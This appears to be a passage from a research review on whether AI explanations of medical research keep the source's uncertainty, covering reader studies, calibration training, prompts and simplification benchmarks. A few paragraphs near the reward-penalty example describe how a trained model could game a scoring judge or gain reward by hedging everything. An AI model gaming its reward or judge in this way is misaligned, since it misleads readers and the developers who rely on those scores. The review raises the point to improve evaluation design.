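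The simple summaries were less helpful to readers who already knew the topic. These readers found them no easier or more interesting than the harder versions, and skipped more of their sections. Each summary had five sections, which readers clicked to open. In the first two studies, the most knowledgeable readers left between 0.7 and 0.9 more sections unopened in the simplest version than in the hardest. Across all readers and versions, the most skipped section was the one on the study's limitations.

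That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the limitations made up 25 percent of the skipped sections and an even spread would have been 20 percent. The evidence about knowledgeable readers is thin. In the first study, it comes from only 26 of 597 readings. In the second, 54 readings came from people who claimed to have written research papers on the topic. Nobody claimed this in the first study, which had stricter recruitment. In the third, moderately knowledgeable readers skipped more of the medium version than of the simplest one.

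The finding suggests putting a caveat, such as "in a small study of adults", in the same sentence as the result, where it is harder to skip than in a separate section on limitations.

### Judging a chatbot's answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the paper on the calibration gap, 301 Americans read answers from three now old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most knew too little about the subjects to check the answers, so they had to rely on the explanations.

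Lay readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In the earlier version, Steyvers and colleagues reported that people gave GPT-3.5's ordinary answers a 77 percent chance of being right on average, while the model was right on 55 percent of the questions in the pool. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure, which makes the overestimate more understandable for people who were used to better answers.

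The participants' trouble telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to excuse. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The ordinary explanations had not given readers the information contained in the models' probabilities.

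Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. This complicates the advice to explain every caveat in full, because the extra words may make an answer look better supported.

Readers understood simple statements of doubt. When an answer began with words such as "I am not sure", people put its chance of being right at about 50 percent. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model expressed low, medium or high confidence according to its internal probability, by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match that probability. Among those, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the study used a chatbot that adjusted its wording in this way, so the benefit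 is an estimate from selected data.

However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. They could recognise that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer. Doubting an answer could still help a real patient, who can then ask a doctor.

All of these statements expressed the model's doubt about its own answer. The experiment doesn't show whether people would respond as sensibly to "the trial was small", which requires them to have some idea why small trials are unreliable.

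### Children

Children begin to understand words for certainty before they start school. In an experiment published in 1989, Chris Moore and colleagues had two puppets give conflicting advice about where an object was hidden. One puppet said it "knew", and the other said it "thought" or "guessed". Three-year-olds didn't distinguish between them, but four-year-olds tended to follow the puppet that "knew".

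In a 2014 study by Patricia Brosseau-Liard and colleagues, 96 four- and five-year-olds generally believed a confident speaker over a hesitant one. But when the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one had been right, the older children were more likely to favour the hesitant speaker.

Children seem to learn later to give a speaker credit for hedging on a mistake. In 2011, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that adults lost trust in people whose confidence didn't match their accuracy, while five- and six-year-olds ignored the mismatch. None of these experiments involved scientific evidence or a chatbot, but they suggest that a six-year-old can understand "scientists aren't sure" and still may not trust a chatbot less for sounding sure when it was wrong.

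## Which instructions, training methods and tests keep uncertainty in a simple answer?

Telling a model to keep its source's level of certainty only partly helps. When Belem and colleagues tried it, about 40 percent of the rewrites still sounded more certain or less certain than the original. Other researchers have taught models to hedge according to the models' own confidence, with larger gains, but they tested this on questions and biographies rather than simplified texts. The usual tests of simplification barely detect the loss of a word like "may".

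### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three sentences to their instructions for the science tasks, one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, averaged over the five main models.

| Task | Original instruction | All three sentences added |
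|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing findings | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| Rewriting findings as news | 64.3 | 41.9 |

With the first two sentences of the instructions, paraphrases still gained certainty more often than they lost it. Adding the third removed most of that bias, with 19.4 percent of the paraphrases gaining certainty and 20.7 percent losing it. Belem and colleagues conclude that such instructions rebalance a model's errors rather than prevent them. Balanced errors are useful to someone who reads hundreds of summaries, but they don't help a patient whose only scan report is explained with too much certainty.

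Some of the remaining 40 percent may be noise, because the judge sometimes reports a change where there is none. The paraphrasing instruction also banned copying phrases, so a model told to preserve certainty had to replace "may suggest" with a different phrase of exactly the same strength. But the ban can't be the main cause, because the news instruction didn't include it and the news rewrites ended up at nearly the same rate.

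The researchers didn't add these sentences to their instruction to simplify X-ray findings. That instruction already had safeguards much like the first two sentences, but nothing about certainty. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues' work on hospital documents, where a warning against turning hedged statements into definite ones reduced the problem only modestly in the versions written for patients.

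### Listing what an answer must include

A developer can also list the facts that every user should get. Yousefi and colleagues tested this in the second half of their audit of advice on quitting smoking. They call their list a factual floor because a model may adapt its tone and vocabulary but not drop the core facts. The prompt required models to name the approved nicotine products and prescription medicines, and to cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. It also prohibited them from leaving out medicines because a user seemed young, or from referring the user to an authority instead of answering.

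The gap between age groups in how often a model named a prescription medicine had been 32 to 67 percentage points. As intended, the prompt reduced it to 10 points or less in every model. Redirects also became rarer in all six models, falling from 50 to 5 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 7 percent to zero in GPT-5.5.

The effects on facts, hedging and length were less consistent. The table compares answers without and with the prompt. The fact counts leave out the pregnancy question, which calls for different advice.

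| Model | Facts out of 7 | Hedging or deferring phrases | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 / 4.66 | 1.78 / 1.54 | 194 / 248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 / 5.08 | 1.50 / 1.63 | 199 / 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 / 5.14 | 3.85 / 2.43 | 1,117 / 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 / 5.77 | 3.45 / 2.81 | 1,123 / 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 / 6.05 | 1.16 / 1.48 | 453 / 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 / 5.53 | 1.83 / 1.66 | 622 / 296 |

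The middle column includes referrals, so the fall for the Gemini models may only mean that they sent fewer people to a doctor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 probably did add some real hedges, because their counts rose slightly while their redirects fell. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that an instruction to apply caveats equally encouraged these two models to include them throughout.

Grok 4.3 started with the most facts and was the only model to lose some. Part of the loss was intended, since the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence, and Grok almost stopped mentioning quitting "cold turkey". But its answers also shrank by half, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83 to 63 percent, although the prompt explicitly asked for those risks. A prompt that improves one model's answers can therefore make another's worse, so developers have to test it on each model separately.

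For a 16-year-old, the larger problem is that the list names the medicines but leaves out what is still unknown about their use at that age. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that the floor should depend on age. Their prompt already made an exception for pregnancy, and none of the pregnancy answers they sampled and read recommended a prescription medicine. A similar exception for minors could have the model name the medicines and explain what is not yet known about them.

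### Checking the source for spin

A simple explanation should not preserve the source's certainty if the source overstates its findings. Yun and colleagues tried several prompts to make models less susceptible to spin in the abstracts of cancer trials. Without these prompts, their 22 models rated a treatment's likely benefit 3.38 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, when the abstract contained spin.

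Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced the gap to 1.94 points. Giving each model its own earlier verdicts reduced it only to 2.59 points, because some of those verdicts were wrong. Asking the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer worked best, reducing the gap to 1.14 points, not far above the 0.71 for human experts.

In one example, GPT-4o Mini rated a screening method 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the neutral one. When it had to look for spin first, its ratings fell to 4 and 2.

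The prompts worked less well on the larger set of trials from other specialties. There the gap started at 1.99 points, and giving models their own verdicts made no difference. None of the cancer trials had a statistically significant main result, so the test can't show whether the prompt would also make models doubt treatments that work. Yun and colleagues applied these prompts only to ratings of the original abstracts, and didn't check whether a model that looks for spin first then writes a more careful summary for a fifth-grader.

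Overall, instructions that name the thing to preserve have a better record than general appeals for accuracy, which made several models' summaries broader in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The long prompt based on Cochrane's rules, which did well in the trial against human authors, was also specific. A short version for everyday use might read like this, though it is an untested example:

> Explain this in plain words. Keep each claim as certain as the source makes it. Say who was studied. If the source says something is unknown, tell me that too.

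### Training a model to state its confidence

Most people who paste in a scan report won't write a prompt like that, so it would be better if the model hedged appropriately without one. An early attempt to train a model to do this came from Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They worked with Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and trained it in three steps:

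1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model merges them into one paragraph and adds statements of confidence, based on how often each claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs named the same band, the merged one might be 90 percent sure of it.
2. The researchers train the first model to write paragraphs like the merged ones.
3. The model writes new paragraphs. A simulated reader uses each one to answer a related question by giving a probability to every answer that the paragraph suggests. The model earns a reward that depends on the probability given to the correct answer.

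The main part of the reward is a logarithm:

> reward = ln(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

This formula gives the highest average reward when the reader's confidence matches the model's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's top answer is right 60 percent of the time. If its paragraph leaves the reader 60 percent sure of that answer, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. If the paragraph leaves the reader 95 percent sure, the average drops to −1.23, because the reward is very low whenever the top answer is wrong. Leaving the reader 50 percent sure gives −0.69, slightly below the best average.

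The trained model was at least as accurate as a version trained only to be correct, and much better calibrated. The improvement held with human readers in place of the simulated one. It also carried over to biomedical questions and to short biographies, a task not used in training.

In the biographies, the model became more accurate partly by making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For example, it was "certain" that one racing-car designer had had "a profound impact" on Formula 1. This could be a serious problem in a plain-language explanation, where vagueness is easy to mistake for simplicity.

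Band and colleagues' approach suits this problem because it scores a text by what a reader concludes from it, though they didn't test it on simplified answers. A developer could have a simulated reader read a simplified article and then estimate how sure the researchers were. A text that dropped "may" would earn a low reward even if it contained no false statement.

### Matching hedges to the model's own confidence

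Band and colleagues needed correct answers for training. A newer approach asks only whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. Gal Yona and colleagues proposed the measure in 2024:

> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. Another model rates how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. If a model names the same director in 12 of 20 answers, its confidence is 0.6. Stating that answer flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6 for faithfulness. If adding "probably" lowers the decisiveness to 0.7, the score rises to 0.9.

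The final figure gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model can't score well on easy questions by always sounding sure. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this idea for training in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They had three open models answer 5,654 trivia questions ten times each, then added a phrase to every answer based on how well it agreed with the other nine. The phrase was "likely" for agreement of 55 to 70 percent, "very likely" for 80 to 90 percent, and "certain" for anything above 90 percent. They then trained each model on its own answers with the phrases added.

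The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when told to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78 with the ordinary prompt. It did almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions. Its accuracy fell slightly, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The training took about two and a half hours on one chip.

However, the trained model's wording was sometimes strange. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A reader would take this as information about Elsley, but it reflected the model's low confidence in its answer. More than half of the model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in this way, because the researchers had assigned those phrases to answers that the model rarely repeated. "I don't know who directed it" would be simpler and more accurate.

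Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, made partial progress without any training. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write standing instructions for other models. The best kind described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score was 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty, about 0.69 with the examples of hedges alone, and 0.75 with the full instructions, so the description added less than the examples did. Human judges preferred the responses produced with the new instructions to those from the simple request 83 percent of the time.

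A prompt designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy can make the model less faithful. Liu and colleagues also tested one such prompt, designed by other researchers, in which the model recalls facts and reflects on them before it answers. It lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.21. The study's ten datasets covered subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense, but none involved simplifying a text.

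### Two kinds of doubt

These methods address the model's doubt about its own answer rather than doubt about the evidence, so they could make a summary of a weak study less accurate. Suppose a trial found that lorvadine, the invented migraine drug, "may" reduce headaches, and the model reports this the same way 20 times out of 20, so its confidence is 1. If the scoring system treats the claim as "lorvadine reduces headaches" and gives "may" a decisiveness of 0.5, the faithfulness score is 0.5. Deleting "may" would raise the score to 1, so the model would learn to misreport the trial.

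A developer could avoid this by treating the strength of the evidence as part of the claim. The model could then state confidently that the evidence is weak.

A second difficulty is that a model's hedges may mean different things in different subjects. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* describes a test of 13 models on 11 datasets. The researchers calculated a model's average confidence when it used a particular phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase on other questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A model's confidence when it says "probably" about film trivia may therefore differ from its confidence when it says "probably" about medicine.

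Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence hardly differed from one phrase to another, which makes small errors easy to achieve. If a model uses "possibly" and "almost certainly" at nearly the same level of confidence, the reader learns little from either phrase.

### Rewarding simplicity without losing certainty

Belem and colleagues suggest training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalising changes in certainty during training, but they didn't test either. The following example, with an invented formula and numbers, shows how a penalty could work.

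> score = reading grades gained − 10 × |δ|

Here δ is the change in expressed certainty between the source and the rewrite, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier. Suppose the source has a readability grade of 14 and a certainty of 0.5, and a model produces two rewrites:

| Rewrite | Grade | Certainty | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In a study of 84 adults, daily lorvadine may have led to fewer headaches." | 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
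| "Lorvadine stops headaches." | 6 | 0.9 | 8 | 4 |

On readability alone, the bold version scores two points higher. The penalty takes four points from the bold version and none from the careful one, so the careful version ends up ahead. Any penalty weight above 5 would produce the same ranking, but a weight below 5 would be too small to change the order.

A developer who worries mainly about overconfidence might penalise only rises in certainty, but the model could then score well by hedging everything. For example, "Lorvadine might or might not do something" could have a grade of 5 and a certainty of 0.1. If only rises are penalised, it scores 9 and beats both of the others. If falls are penalised too, it scores 5, which is below the careful version.

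If most of the training texts are tentative, a model can benefit from constant hedging even when it is penalized for understating certainty. Suppose 80 out of 100 sources have a certainty of 0.5 and the other 20 have a certainty of 0.9. A model that writes "may" every time, with a certainty of 0.5, loses nothing on the first group and four points on each of the others, for an average penalty of 0.8 points. If using a stock phrase makes its text one grade easier to read, the readability gain outweighs that penalty. This mix is realistic, because only about one in five recent Cochrane summaries reached a firm conclusion. With equal numbers of firm and tentative sources, the average penalty would be two points, which is more than the readability gain.

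Long texts give a model more ways to change certainty without being penalised. Suppose an article is tentative about a drug's benefit (0.5) and firm about a side effect (0.9). A rewrite that swaps these certainty levels has the same average, 0.7, so a penalty based on the average would be zero. The developer would have to compare the certainty of each claim and also penalise missing claims, or the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out whatever is uncertain.

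The penalty also depends on the accuracy of the judge that measures it, and a model trained against one judge could learn to exploit its mistakes. Using the judge as a filter may be safer. The model would write several versions, the judge would reject any that changed the certainty, and the reader would get the simplest one left. Belem and colleagues list this as another option for future work.

### What simplification tests reward

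SimpleText, a competition at the CLEF conference, gives teams sentences and abstracts from Cochrane reviews to simplify. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes the task as keeping the key facts, using accessible vocabulary and removing "unnecessary statistical detail". A detail is unnecessary only if the text also expresses the uncertainty in words, as Cochrane requires its own authors to do.

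The competition's main score, SARI, compares the words that a system added, kept and deleted with a simplification written by a person. If the human version has "may" and the system's version doesn't, the system loses some credit, but it might lose as much for leaving out "people". Two systems could get similar scores even if one had changed the strength of a medical claim and the other had only chosen a different synonym.

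Writerslogic's entry with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest SARI score among the systems that simplified one sentence at a time. Its prompt, like the team's prompt for GPT-4o-mini, told the model to delete statistical details. It didn't mention hedges or the certainty of the evidence, but its rules to keep most of the original words and leave simple ones alone may have protected some hedges.

Deleting the statistics often seems harmless, but it can hide important uncertainty. In one of the team's examples, the source gives a risk ratio of 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.32, from seven studies with 105,839 participants. Readers lose little without the interval, because every value in it is a large reduction in risk. The same rule would also delete the interval from the breast cancer trial that Yun and colleagues used, where it was the main sign that the apparent benefit could be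 due to chance.

The entry's selection method had a similar weakness. The model wrote five versions of each sentence, and a formula picked the best. The formula gave the most weight, 0.40, to the share of the source's words that a version kept. In the 19-word sentence about lorvadine from the start of this report, deleting "may have" would lower the score by 0.40 × 2/19, or about 0.04 points, the same as deleting any other two words.

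In a second SimpleText task, systems look for errors in simplified texts. The five error categories cover problems such as leaked instructions, repetition and unsupported additions, but none is specifically for a lost hedge. For example, changing "lorvadine may reduce headaches" to "lorvadine reduces headaches" adds no new topic, so the error doesn't fit any of the categories well.

Other common measures have the same gap. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) used 21 of them to compare two models' simplifications of biomedical abstracts with human ones. They included readability grades, overlap in wording and topic, similarity of meaning, and toxicity, but none measured expressed certainty. Mistral Small 3 matched the human writers' score of 0.91 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

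A high similarity score doesn't show that a rewrite kept the original's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to sound more certain, and the typical edit changed only two words. They measured how similar the edited findings were to the originals, using a different method from BERTScore, and the median score was close to the maximum of 1.

Githinji and colleagues also found that the human simplifications were about 9 percent longer than the originals, while the models' were about 16 percent shorter, even though the prompt had told the models not to summarise. People seem to have used the extra words to explain things. A benchmark that rewards brevity would discourage such explanations and leave less room for a sentence about the limits of the evidence.

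### A test that constant hedging would fail

A better benchmark could use several versions of the same source, much as Paschali and colleagues did with scan reports. For medical research, the versions might state that a drug "reduces", "probably reduces" or "may reduce" headaches, with everything else the same. A good simplification would preserve these differences. A model that always writes "may" would fail on two of the three versions, as would one that never hedges.

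The same sources could test the effect of simplifying alone. The model would rewrite each version once in plain words and once at the original reading level, with the same instruction to preserve the level of certainty. If the plain rewrites were harder to tell apart than the others, simplification would be the likely cause.

The final test should use lay readers, who could each read one version and answer the question Holst and colleagues used in their glasses trials, whether "not enough is known to be sure". If readers of the "may" version agreed no more often than readers of the "reduces" version, the model would have kept "may" but failed to convey the uncertainty.
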